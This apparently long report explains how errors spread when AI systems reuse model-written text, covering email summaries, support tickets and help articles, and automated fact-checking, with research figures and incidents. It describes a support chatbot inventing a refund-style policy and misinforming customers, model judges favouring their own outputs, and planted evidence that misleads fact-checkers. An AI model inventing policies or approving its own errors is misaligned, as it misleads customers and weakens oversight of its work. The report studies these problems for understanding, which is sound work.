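In advisory CW1226324, quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft attributed the problem to a "code issue". Customers first reported it on 21 January. Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February, was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by 24 February. Only two folders appeared to be affected, although DIGIT reported that Copilot could potentially read entire threads within them, including incoming messages. Microsoft's notice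 appeared on a support dashboard for NHS workers in England. According to TahawulTech, the NHS told the BBC that the contents of any processed emails would remain with the people who created them, and that the fault had not exposed patient information.

The fault was in the rule that excludes this mail from Copilot. Companies need such a rule because Copilot otherwise reads the mail. After the fix, Office365ITPros tested Copilot Chat by sending a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking about the project. Copilot found the email, and only the label kept it from disclosing the contents.

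If Lena asks Copilot what she promised Omar, the model can read a message that it drafted and treat it as evidence of the promise. That is reasonable if she checked the message before sending it. The Drafts folder is a weaker source because it can contain text that nobody approved, such as a Copilot draft that Lena saved and decided not to send. The incident does not show how many of the exposed emails came from a model, because the advisory concerned labels and folders rather than authorship.

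### Why repeated passes lose information

Information theory gives a limit on what a chain of summaries can preserve. Write X for Lena's original email and Y for a text derived from it. The mutual information between them, in bits, is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is a reader's uncertainty about the original before reading Y, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(X|Y) ranges from zero, when Y is a perfect copy of the original, to H(X), when Y is blank.

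Now let Y₁ be a summary of the email and Y₂ a text that someone or something produces from that summary. The data-processing inequality is

I(X;Y₂) ≤ I(X;Y₁)

It holds on one condition: whoever produces Y₂ sees only Y₁ and has no other access to the original. The proof adds up what the two texts together reveal about X, in two different orders:

I(X;Y₁) + I(X;Y₂|Y₁) = I(X;Y₂) + I(X;Y₁|Y₂)

The second term on the left is the information Y₂ adds about X for a reader who already has Y₁, which is zero by the condition. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Y₂) cannot exceed I(X;Y₁).

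If the summary leaves out the quarry, no model, however capable, can recover it from the summary. A model may guess from general knowledge that stone deliveries often depend on a quarry, but it would make the same guess if Lena's delivery had no conditions.

The inequality limits how much information can survive but does not predict how fast it is lost. An exact copy, for example, loses nothing. Mutual information also does not measure whether readers draw the right conclusion. If a faulty program always moved dates forward by one day, it would preserve all the information, since anyone who knew about the fault could reverse it, but Omar's fitters would still come on the wrong day.

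A simple model shows how losses could add up. Suppose each summary keeps any given detail with probability 0.9, independently of earlier summaries. The chance that a detail survives five passes is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If the detail answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, it carries one bit at the start, 0.9 bits after one summary and 0.59 after five. An email with twelve such details would keep about seven on average after five summaries, and the chance that all twelve survive is about 0.2%. In practice, the chance of survival is less uniform. A detail prominent enough to survive the first summary probably has a better chance in the next one.

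If Gmail refreshes a summary five times by rereading the thread each time, the latest summary is still only one step from the original emails. Losses accumulate when assistants work from earlier output instead of the thread, for example when someone forwards a summary, a colleague's assistant turns it into a project update, and another person's assistant shortens the update for a manager.

### Translating the same text a hundred times

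Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied chains that meet the condition. They took 150 passages of 100 to 200 words from each of book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. A model translated each passage from English into another language and back 100 times, each time starting from the previous result. The main experiments used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

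In one news item, a lorry driver's load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The driver was fined an unstated amount. Llama repeatedly translated the story into Thai and back. After two rounds, the car was only damaged. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation. Each version is fluent, and a reader without the original would have no particular reason to doubt it.

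The researchers scored the texts with FActScore, which splits a passage into claims and checks each one against a reference, here the original passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the checking. The score fell faster when the texts passed through languages further from English. The average rate of decline through Thai was about two and a half to five and a half times the rate through French, depending on the model and the type of text.

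Fewer claims survived in longer chains. When each round went through both French and Thai, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation, only about 6% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds, or 30 translations. The score after 100 rounds was 4%, so most of the loss happened in the first ten.

Email correspondents often use different companies' assistants, so results from chains that mix models are relevant here. French and Thai chains that used both models declined at close to the rate of chains that used only Mistral, the weaker of the two. A good assistant therefore offers limited protection when the other correspondent uses a poor one.

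Texts also drifted without translation. In a smaller test, the models repeatedly rephrased 30 news articles in English. They were instructed to preserve each text's full meaning, but factual accuracy was still falling after 100 rounds.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, reduced the distortion. With the temperature almost at zero and French as the other language, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. A model without randomness gives the same output for the same input, so once a round returns the text unchanged, every later round will too. Telling the model not to add, omit or modify any details also reduced the distortion, preserving more than a bare request to translate.

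### Handing over twelve facts

The outcome was very different when a more capable model passed on short work messages. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, generated handover notes that each contained exactly twelve facts, such as who owned a ticket, a deadline, a budget or an action that nobody should take. A model rewrote each note in full, and the next model saw only that version, for six handovers in all. A separate check then used the text to answer twelve questions and compared the answers with the original facts.

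With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the relay, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six handovers in every format tested. In ordinary prose, the share of surviving facts fell by 0.4 percentage points between the first handover and the sixth. When the prompt also told the model to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word, nothing was lost.

Zeng also tested whether an extra task would affect how many facts the model kept. Before rewriting each note, the model had to choose the most urgent item and explain the choice. This made it write 24% to 53% more text, but the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points.

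The same task was much harder for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. After six handovers, between 61% and 82% of the facts remained, depending on the format. Prose with the precise instruction began at 96% and fell to 82%. JSON, in which every note had the same six headings, began at 80% and fell only to about 75%. The small model had trouble fitting the facts under the headings, but it tended to keep those it had placed there. The format hardly mattered with the stronger model.

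The small model did not correct errors in any of the formats. After the third handover, Zeng replaced the name of a task's owner with another plausible name and let the model continue. The wrong name was still there three handovers later in 83% to 100% of cases, about as often as correct names survived. Nothing else in the note indicated who the owner should be, so the model had no basis for correcting it. The wrong name did not noticeably damage the other eleven facts.

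In Omar's thread, the unconditional date is an error of this kind. A more reliable assistant is less likely to drop the condition, but if it does, its reliability makes the error more likely to go uncorrected.

### Documents that models edit many times

Preserving a text is easier than editing it, so Zeng's result does not show that capable models have solved the problem. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long sequences of edits to documents from 52 professional fields, including programming, crystallography and music notation. Three of the leading models of spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 interactions, and the other models did worse.

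The damage was uneven because the models made relatively few errors, but severe ones. If every interaction had caused the same percentage loss, losing 25% over 20 interactions would have meant about 1.4% each time, which someone reading each new version could easily miss. Larger documents, longer sequences and irrelevant files in the workspace all made the results worse. Giving the models tools did not help.

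Zeng explains such differences by arguing that information collapses in pipelines whose stages transform the content, whereas his models only had to restate it. He cites an experiment by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. The document edits fit this explanation, since each one required a change. The poor translation result also fits, although the models in that experiment were also much weaker.

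Email falls somewhere in between, because most messages are short, like Zeng's notes, but summarising and replying both change the text. Summaries are meant to leave things out, so for a chain of them, Zeng's 97% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

### Four kinds of damage

The worktop thread contains several different errors, and the experiments do not detect all of them equally well:

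- **Omission:** the summary leaves out that the cabinets need to be level.
- **Changed meaning:** the date on which the stone might arrive becomes the date on which the fitters will install it.
- **Added claim:** Omar's reply thanks Lena for a confirmation that she never gave.
- **Lost hedge:** "should arrive" becomes "arrive".

FActScore checks the claims in the new text, so it catches changed and added claims but can give a perfect score to a text that leaves things out. Mohamed and colleagues also compared the words in each version with those in the original, which detects omissions but can't always distinguish them from harmless rewording. Zeng's questions show when one of the twelve facts is missing or changed, but they cannot detect a fact that a model invented.

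Neither experiment counted lost hedges separately. This gap matters for email, where people often write about plans that may change. A hedge is easy to lose because it is only a word or two and the sentence reads better without it, but losing it can change what the recipient does. Omar could have delayed booking the fitters if he had known that the date was provisional.

### How far the experiments apply to office email

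An email is more likely to go through three or four passes than 100, and today's assistants use much larger models than the ones that replaced a lorry driver with a bus. The people in a thread can also correct mistakes, which nobody could do in the experiments. Lena, for example, may notice that Omar has thanked her for a confirmation and write back.

The original messages usually remain in the mailbox, so a later summary can draw on them directly. When it does, the data-processing inequality no longer applies to the chain of summaries, because it requires each step to see only the previous step's output. This is the main reason to expect less damage in email than in a relay. The relay experiments apply most directly when a summary leaves the thread, or when a person acts on a summary without opening the original messages.

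On phones and Macs, Copilot in Outlook can write a summary in the language of the app instead of the language of the email, as Microsoft's *Summarize an email thread with Copilot in Outlook* explains. The summary is then also a translation. The reader may not know the original language well enough to check it, and may need the assistant again to reply.

Links in a summary let the reader return to the original email. Copilot's summaries in Outlook may include numbered citations, each of which opens the corresponding email in the thread. If Omar had seen such a link next to the delivery date and followed it, he would have found the condition immediately. Bowdoin College suggests that when a summary looks wrong, its staff ask Copilot to show the parts of the email that support it. Copilot's reply is also model-written, so it is safer to use it to find the passage than to accept it as proof.

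A citation can support only what the summary includes, so it does not lead the reader to the cabinets if the summary never mentions them. It may also stop working once the summary leaves the mailbox, because a recipient without the thread has nothing to open. The cited email may repeat an earlier mistake. If Jo follows a link for the delivery date to Omar's reply, she finds him thanking Lena for confirming 12 March. She would have to go back one more message to learn about the quarry.

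## Support chats that become tickets and help articles

Support software can carry text further than email does, because it can turn one customer's conversation into a help article that the company publishes as its own. Intercom, Zendesk, ServiceNow and Microsoft (with Dynamics 365) all sell support software in which models do much of the writing. A chatbot answers a customer and passes the conversation to an employee if it cannot solve the problem. The conversation becomes a ticket, a record that stays open until someone resolves it (ServiceNow and Microsoft call it a case). A model summarises the chat for the employee and suggests a reply. After the employee resolves the ticket, a model can draft an article from it, and the chatbot may use that article to answer later customers.

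### A refund period that nobody set

In this invented example, a camping equipment shop gives refunds within 30 days. Priya bought a tent 45 days ago and asks the shop's chatbot whether she can still return it. The chatbot tells her she has 60 days. She fills in the returns form, which rejects her order, so she asks for a person and reaches Tom.

| Step | Text | Who appears to stand behind it |
|---|---|---|
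| Chatbot's answer | "You can get a refund within 60 days." | The chatbot |
| Summary for Tom | "Customer is within the 60-day refund period, but the form rejects her order." | The support system |
| Suggested reply, which Tom approves | "You're within our 60-day refund period, so I've approved your refund by hand." | Tom |
| Help article | "Cause: the form does not accept purchases older than 30 days. Resolution: contact us for a refund, available for 60 days." | The shop |

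The most important change happens in the summary, which presents the 60-day refund period as background to Priya's problem with the form, not as something the chatbot told her. Tom is dealing with the form, so he has little reason to look up the refund period. Once he approves the reply, the ticket contains an employee's statement of the 60-day period, supported by an actual refund.

The form correctly rejected the order, but the article now describes the rejection as a fault. When another customer asks about refunds, the chatbot can find the article and cite it for the answer "60 days". Anyone who checks the article will find the same answer there.

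### The handover and the summary

Zendesk stores a conversation that only a chatbot has handled as an "AI agent ticket", marked with a bot icon and a badge. Zendesk's *Understanding AI agent tickets for AI agent only conversations* explains that it becomes a regular ticket when it is escalated to an employee. Some functions that skip AI agent tickets, including suggested replies and data exports, then start to work on it.

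Zendesk turns ticket summaries on by default for customers who buy its Copilot add-on. A summary has up to 100 words and may cover the conversation with the chatbot. For live chats, summaries are available only after the chat has ended or gone quiet. If an employee refreshes the summary manually, Zendesk saves it in a ticket field, where reports, prepared replies and other software can use it.

Intercom can post a summary as an internal note whenever its chatbot, Fin, hands over a conversation. A company using Intercom has to add this step itself and needs the Expert plan, according to Tyrangiel in *Trigger AI conversation summaries using Workflows*.

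No one approves these summaries before employees see them, which is reasonable for a reading aid as long as the original is at hand. Ada's *Attach chat summaries to handoff transcripts* describes a helpful layout, with the summary below the last message of the full chat. With this layout, Tom could have scrolled up and seen that the 60 days came from the chatbot, though he would still have needed the policy to know that the number was wrong.

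### Suggested replies

Zendesk's "auto assist" function suggests replies to support tickets, and an employee has to approve each reply before the function sends it. To write a suggestion, the model reads the ticket's public comments and internal notes. According to Zendesk's *About auto assist*, these include replies that the model generated earlier and the employee approved. This is reingestion within a single ticket, with the model's earlier text appearing as the employee's comments.

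Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets* confirms that approved replies go out under the employee's name. The ticket's event log records these replies, and Zendesk's *Release notes through 2026 04 10* (2026) reports that the log now also includes employees' edits. An investigator can therefore learn from the log that a model drafted Tom's reply, but a colleague who reads only the conversation sees Tom's name on it.

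The model draws first on help articles and "procedures", which are a company's instructions for handling a type of request. If it finds nothing relevant there, it uses similar solved tickets. This order protects the shop if the search finds an article with its refund policy. If the policy is missing, the model may use Tom's ticket, with no official text to contradict it.

Zendesk can also withhold suggestions whose confidence scores are too low. The score takes into account whether a reply avoids unsupported or invented information, but a reply that repeats Tom's ticket could pass because the ticket does, in a sense, support it.

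Intercom's assistant for employees, also called Copilot, can draw on a wider range of sources, including the last four months of a team's chats and tickets as well as help articles, as Sher explains in *How to use Copilot*. The employee can open the sources, edit the answer and decide whether to send it. They can also save it as a macro, a prepared reply that colleagues can reuse without asking Copilot. Old conversations are a risky source when a policy changes. In 2024, Quinn asked Intercom for a way to stop Copilot from reusing a particular conversation, in *The ability to manually mark a previous conversation or answer as incorrect*.

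### Articles drafted from resolved cases

All four platforms can draft help articles from past cases, but they differ in what starts the process and whether a person has to approve the result:

| Platform | What starts a draft | Before the article goes live |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Regular analysis of conversations that Fin failed to resolve | A person accepts or rejects each recommendation |
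| Zendesk | An administrator requests or accepts a draft | A person publishes it |
| ServiceNow | An employee clicks a button on a resolved case | An employee reviews it, then saves or publishes it |
| Dynamics 365 | An employee resolves a case or closes a chat | A person reviews it, unless the company has turned on automatic publishing |

Dynamics 365 allows the most automation. Microsoft's *Update knowledge base using Customer Knowledge Management Agent* (2025) announced the feature's general release for 31 October 2025. When an employee resolves a case, the software compares it with existing articles and writes a new one if it finds a gap. The inputs include the case notes, emails and conversation summary. Administrators can change most inputs, but not the emails or the summary. Priya's summary could therefore go straight into the article.

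Two settings determine whether anyone has to read that article before it is published. An administrator can give new articles the status "Pending", so that a reviewer has to mark each one as compliant. The administrator can also have the software publish compliant articles as soon as they are created, either for employees and Copilot only or on customer websites too. If new articles count as compliant by default and automatic publishing is on, nobody has to approve the text. The software can also process up to 100,000 old cases in one run, and nobody can stop the run once it has started.

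A model may then use a model-written article to write emails. Microsoft's *Add knowledge citations to case resolution* (2026) announced that the software's emails telling customers how it resolved their case would cite the articles it used. As with citations in email summaries, the cited text may contain the same mistake as the email.

ServiceNow involves an employee at each step, but a model may draft the help article from notes that a model also drafted. Castro, a ServiceNow employee, describes a function that drafts resolution notes from chat transcripts and other case data, and ServiceNow's *KB generation* lists resolution notes among the inputs for articles. The article first appears with a notice that Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI software, drafted it and that the employee should check it before saving. According to ServiceNow's *Generate a knowledge article from the CSM Configurable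 Workspace and classic environment*, the notice disappears when the employee saves or publishes the article. The guide describes the article at that point as "no longer a Now LLM Service generated article", though its wording may be unchanged. The article stays linked to the case, so a reader with access can trace it back, but the link does not show who wrote which sentence.

Zendesk's main tool for building a help centre produces up to 40 drafts from the previous 30 days of solved tickets. It uses only tickets that began as emails or web forms, so it would not include a chat like Priya's. A newer tool, which Zendesk (2026) opened for early access in May, drafts individual articles from ticket data but does not publish them by itself.

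Other vendors also leave publication to people. Salesforce saves articles from its Agentforce IT Service as drafts, and NICE's *Generating Knowledge Articles* requires an extra permission to publish one directly.

Some companies plan both to draft help articles automatically from resolved tickets and to add help articles to their chatbots' sources. GitLab's *Knowledge Base Features and Roadmap* lists the drafting as work in progress and gives November 2025 as the date for the chatbot change. GitLab also requires a reviewer to check each article, according to its *Creating and updating a knowledge article*.

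### What approval can catch

*Generating Knowledge Center Content from Customer Service Conversations* (Zihna, 2025) describes an early Intercom system that took an answer from a conversation and asked the employee to approve it as a "snippet", a short entry for Intercom's AI agent, Fin, to use. By July 2024, employees were accepting only 12% of snippets. Filtering out poor conversations and duplicates raised this to 28%.

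Intercom then moved the decision from the employees who answer customers to specialists who maintain the chatbot's content, and began to require evidence from several conversations. The approval rate rose to 60%. These are the company's own figures, and they are not error rates. Employees rejected many snippets for being duplicates or applying to only one customer, some rejected good snippets because they had no time to check them, and approved snippets can also be wrong.

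Approved text spreads quickly. Customers added more than 5,000 suggestions to their help content in the first month, and articles containing them had already contributed to more than 100,000 conversations. With the earlier version, people copied up to 30% of the information from snippets into articles. Deleting a false snippet does not remove these copies.

Evidence from several conversations helps most when the conversations are independent. Suppose employees give a wrong answer 5% of the time. If three employees look up the refund period separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. If all three instead approve a suggestion that a model took from Tom's ticket, the software still records three matching answers, but they have a single source, so the chance that all three are wrong is one in 20, the same as for one answer.

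Intercom's filters address part of this problem. The early version discarded AI-generated answers. The current one ignores conversations in which an employee repeated Fin's answer, according to Sher's *Use AI-powered content recommendations to improve Fin*. This should exclude Priya's conversation. But suppose another customer asks about refunds a week later and Fin has no answer. Tom's colleague asks Copilot, which finds Tom's reply, and she sends it to the customer. The software may treat this as an employee filling a gap in Fin's knowledge, which is what it searches for.

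A reviewer can open the conversations behind the resulting recommendation to check whether employees gave this answer, but the conversations won't show where employees got it. Fin can use an accepted snippet immediately, while an article can first be saved as a draft. Intercom lets administrators filter for content "Created by Fin", so this text stays identifiable for longer than in ServiceNow.

### Accurate summaries of false statements

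Researchers usually judge a summary by comparing it with the conversation. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older Llama 3.1 70B could do this for dialogue summaries, sentence by sentence. All three had difficulty spotting sentences that changed the meaning of the original. Priya's summary makes this kind of change by stating the chatbot's claim as fact.

*FECT* (2025) examines claims that models make about contact-centre calls. In one example, a recording contained only a voicemail, but when asked what the customer had called about, the model answered "the management system". Checking the answer against the recording would catch this mistake. Like FActScore, the paper's method splits a text into small claims and checks each one, here against the conversation.

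The same method could miss the refund error. It would split Tom's summary into "there is a 60-day refund period" and "the customer is within it", then check each against the chat. Both would pass, because the chatbot stated the first and Priya's order date supports the second. A low error rate for summaries would do little to protect the shop, because an accurate summary of a chat repeats the chatbot's mistakes. Comparing the summary with the refund policy would reveal the error.

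Neither paper follows an error past the claim or summary into a reply and an article, and Zihna's figures start with answers employees have already given. Multiplying the error rates of separate stages would not fill this gap, because each stage depends on the one before. For example, if Tom trusts the summary, he is less likely to question the suggested reply.

### When chatbots invented policies

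In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that the program logged them out when they switched computers. One of them emailed the company and received a reply from "Sam", a chatbot, citing a new policy that allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed, and some users cancelled their subscriptions before Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, publicly corrected the answer. Truell described it as an incorrect response from a support bot and did not mention an earlier ticket or article, so the incident is not evidence of reingestion. Cursor later began labelling AI-written support emails.

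In an older case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt in November 2022 that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but the page it linked to ruled this out. A British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation in 2024. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and it may not have used a language model at all. The case does show an employee correcting a chatbot's answer instead of repeating it as policy. When Moffatt complained, a representative acknowledged that the chatbot's words were misleading and pointed him to the page.

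### Keeping policies apart from tickets

The shop could prevent the refund error from spreading by keeping the refund period in one document that only the people who set the policy can change. Articles drawn from tickets would link to that document instead of stating the period itself. They could still explain how to fill in the returns form, which employees often learn from real cases.

Keeping official instructions in a separate category is not enough if models can draft them from tickets. In Zendesk, procedures are the primary source for suggested replies, but Zendesk's *Using Knowledge copilot to generate and maintain your knowledge base EAP* describes a tool that can draft procedures from tickets as well as from articles. A person has to publish the draft and needs to know whether a detail such as the refund period came from the policy or from a ticket.

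Software can also look for contradictions. Every Sunday, Intercom searches a company's articles, snippets and web pages for them and prepares around 15 for a person to review. The search may flag the conflict between "30 days" and "60 days" if the official refund policy is among these sources, but it can't if the shop never wrote its policy down.

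## Fact-checking text and evidence that models wrote

Intercom's weekly search for contradictions compares a company's texts only with one another. A fact-check uses outside evidence, so it can catch an error repeated throughout a help centre. But models now do some of the checking, and they may also have written the text under review and the evidence.

### The steps of an automated check

Automated fact-checking systems usually identify the claims in a text, retrieve evidence for each one, and then give a verdict, according to *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026). *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which sets tasks for a research competition, also lists searching for earlier fact-checks of the same claim and writing a justification of the verdict.

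In an invented example, a Swiss canton's website has a 2017 notice in German saying that a bridge's next full inspection is due in 2019. The canton later postponed the inspection. When a model translates and shortens the old notices for English readers, this one becomes "Full inspection: 2019". A news site then asks a model for an article about the bridge. The model finds the English notice and writes, "Engineers last inspected the bridge fully in 2019."

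Before publication, a checking program takes four steps:

1. It splits the article into claims, including "a full inspection took place in 2019".
2. It searches the web and finds the English notice, a local history page and an encyclopedia entry. Models wrote the page and the entry from the English notice.
3. A model compares the claim with the three texts and judges it supported.
4. The news site publishes the article and stores the verdict, which the program will reuse when another article makes the same claim.

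Model-written text can enter a fact-check as the draft, as evidence or as an earlier verdict. In this case, the errors arise before the check starts. The translation keeps the date of the planned inspection but omits that it was only planned, and the draft then reports the inspection as completed. The program checks the draft's English sentence by searching in English, so it is unlikely to find the German notice.

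### Newsrooms and platforms that check this way

The German news magazine Der Spiegel built a similar tool, which was still in beta when the Online News Association's *Case Study* described it. A fact-checker pastes in an article, and the tool extracts names, dates, places and other factual statements. It checks each one against the model's own knowledge and web search results, then gives it a confidence score. Fact-checkers investigate the statements with low scores. The false inspection date could well get a high score because three web pages support it, and fact-checkers would then not investigate it.

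Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, builds tools that detect when someone repeats a claim already known to be false. This saves fact-checkers from repeating their work, but a mistake in the first verdict affects every later match.

On X, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts through a programme called Community Notes. X displays a note only after raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Since July 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI accounts that write notes. Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, counted 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. They wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of displayed notes. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

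Li and Bakker (2026) describe the design of their own AI writer in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. The system wrote 1,614 notes in three months. xAI's model Grok searches the web and X for evidence, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini reads the post and Grok's findings and decides whether to write a note. GPT-5-mini declined to write notes on 29.0% of posts because they were unlikely to mislead anyone, and on another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. Software checks that each note's links work, that its length is right and that its wording is not too opinionated.

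GPT-5-mini therefore relies on another model's account of the evidence. If Grok misreports a page, the final checks are unlikely to catch the error, because a working link does not show that the page supports the note.

Li and Bakker kept existing notes and ratings out of this system's input, so it does not use earlier verdicts. Other designs do use existing notes. For example, *Needs More Ratings* (2026) describes research on "supernotes", which combine several proposed notes into one. Because AI accounts write so many notes, a system that produces supernotes would often take model-written text as input.

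People still decide which notes appear, and raters across the political spectrum rated Li and Bakker's AI notes more highly than human notes. On posts that had both kinds, raters credited the AI notes with good sources more often (58.2% against 51.2%). Among ratings that found at least some fault, however, raters called the AI notes incorrect about as often as the human ones (24.0% against 22.6%, not a significant difference). Raters perceived the AI notes as better in sourcing and tone, but the ratings do not establish that they were more accurate.

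### AI-written reference material as support

People also cite model-written evidence in fact-checks. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of the human notes (about 35) cited x.com/grok, the account through which Grok answers questions on X, compared with 0.4% of their AI writer's notes (about six). These numbers are small, but each of these notes used a chatbot's output as a source for a correction.

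Grokipedia, a Grok-written encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, is a much larger case. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites an analysis by the company Ahrefs that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with roughly 25 million of Wikipedia. The count shows that AI systems present Grokipedia to users as a source, but it doesn't measure how many of the cited statements were false.

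In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes finding 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labelled "fact-checked by Grok". Another article merged him with a baseball coach of the same name. DiResta and Robertson found no sign of any article changing between 24 April 2026 and their report in August, while readers' suggestions went unanswered. According to Adair, updates resumed in late September.

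Grokipedia copied hundreds of thousands of articles from Wikipedia before adding material from elsewhere. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of the two encyclopedias, cites a review of 1,800 heavily edited Wikipedia articles that found Grokipedia's versions highly derivative. A fact-checker that finds the same statement in both encyclopedias may therefore have only one independent source for it.

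### Why agreement between copies is weak evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Start with the odds that a claim is true, meaning the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each new source multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(source states the claim, if it is true) ÷ P(source states the claim, if it is false)

A source that would state the claim 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false has a ratio of 3. Take even prior odds, 1 to 1, and three such sources that are independent, so that whether one states the claim depends only on whether it is true and not on what the others state. The odds become

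1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1

and the probability that the claim is true is 27 ÷ 28, or about 96%.

Now let the second and third texts be copies of the first. They would repeat the claim whether it was true or false, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 once the first text is known:

1 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 to 1

The probability is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. A checker that treats the copies as independent overstates the odds by a factor of nine.

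Many real texts are partly independent. Suppose the second and third writers each copy the first text half of the time and research the claim the other half. Once the first text has stated the claim, the chance that the second also states it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The second text's ratio is then 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33, and so is the third's. The odds are 3 × 1.33 × 1.33, or about 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%.

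A program cannot do this calculation without knowing how the texts are related. As with Omar's reply, a search for copied passages misses the link when the wording has changed, so a model's rewritten copy looks like an independent source.

Requiring agreement between different kinds of people does not solve this problem either. Community Notes' rating system protects against notes that please only one political side, but left-wing and right-wing raters who open the same link and find it convincing have still consulted only one source.

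### Models judging their own text

On Grokipedia, Grok also reviews proposed edits, including its own. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. These rates show no obvious favouritism, but they can't rule it out, because Grok and the site's readers suggest different edits. The rejections also don't show that Grok is good at catching its own errors. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Elon Musk's entry that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although files released the day before mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted it.

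Controlled research on the subject grew after *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024). The paper defined self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by people or other models, and self-recognition as the ability to tell its own outputs apart from those texts. A model can prefer its own texts without recognising them. In tests with news summaries, models had some ability to recognise their own writing, and this ability correlated with self-preference.

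A model that usually writes the best answer should often choose its own, so a high rate of self-preference does not prove bias. Later experiments tried to separate bias from accurate judgment. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the scores that judges gave their own answers with "gold" scores meant to represent true quality. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. It found that stronger models were no fairer to their competitors. Asking judges to compare answers on one quality at a time, instead of overall, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

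Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, introduced a stricter control. They took questions that a judge had itself answered wrongly or less well, and measured how likely it was to choose its own answer over a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model and measured again:

self-preference = P(judge chooses its own worse answer) − P(judge chooses another model's worse answer)

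On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42% of the time, so only 23.3 points of the first figure were self-preference. On mathematics problems, it chose its own wrong answers 21.4% of the time, which was 3.8 points less often than it chose other models'. After controlling for how often other models' wrong answers were chosen, only 10.4% of the originally measured self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons.

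Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the test with news summaries from 2024. On one set of articles, GPT-4 chose its own worse summary 49.2% of the time and other models' worse summaries almost 18 percentage points more often, which reversed the original result. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, and most of the judges in these experiments were older models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

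The ten models in *Know Thyself?* could hardly name a text's author, and they also did poorly when asked only whether they had written it themselves. If each model had written a tenth of the texts, answering "no" every time would have been right in 90% of cases, and most of the models did worse than that. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews other experiments, whose results were as mixed as those of St. Amand and colleagues. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that researchers could make one small model claim or deny having written a text by adjusting a pattern they had found in its internal activity.

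For fact-checking, the wrong answers that Llama chose from other models are as worrying as the wrong answers it chose from its own. The choices from other models suggest that a judge often makes mistakes because it does not know the answer. A model that writes a false date because it has learned it may approve that date when checking the article later, even if it does not recognise or favour its own writing. Another model that has learned the same date would approve it too.

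### Checkers given machine-written evidence

Evidence should correct such mistakes, but a model may not use it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) removed the supporting facts from the evidence and asked models for a verdict again. The models often gave the same verdict, which suggests they relied on what they learned in training. Ordinary accuracy scores don't reveal this problem, because a model can give the right verdict without using the evidence. When the same model also wrote the draft, both the claim and the verdict may come from what it learned in training.

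Models that do use the evidence can be misled if it is false. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) tested fact-checking systems by adding machine-written documents to the collection the systems searched or altering documents already in it. Both changes considerably reduced accuracy on three benchmarks. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2023) later classified such attacks. An attacker could plant misleading evidence or disguise relevant evidence so that the system overlooked it. Both approaches greatly weakened the tested systems.

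These experiments tested deliberate deception on systems older than today's models. In the bridge example, nobody tried to deceive the checker. Planted evidence is written to produce a wrong verdict, while an ordinary model-written page may be mostly correct, with a few unintended errors. A news site therefore can't infer from a high attack success rate how often ordinary pages will mislead its checker.

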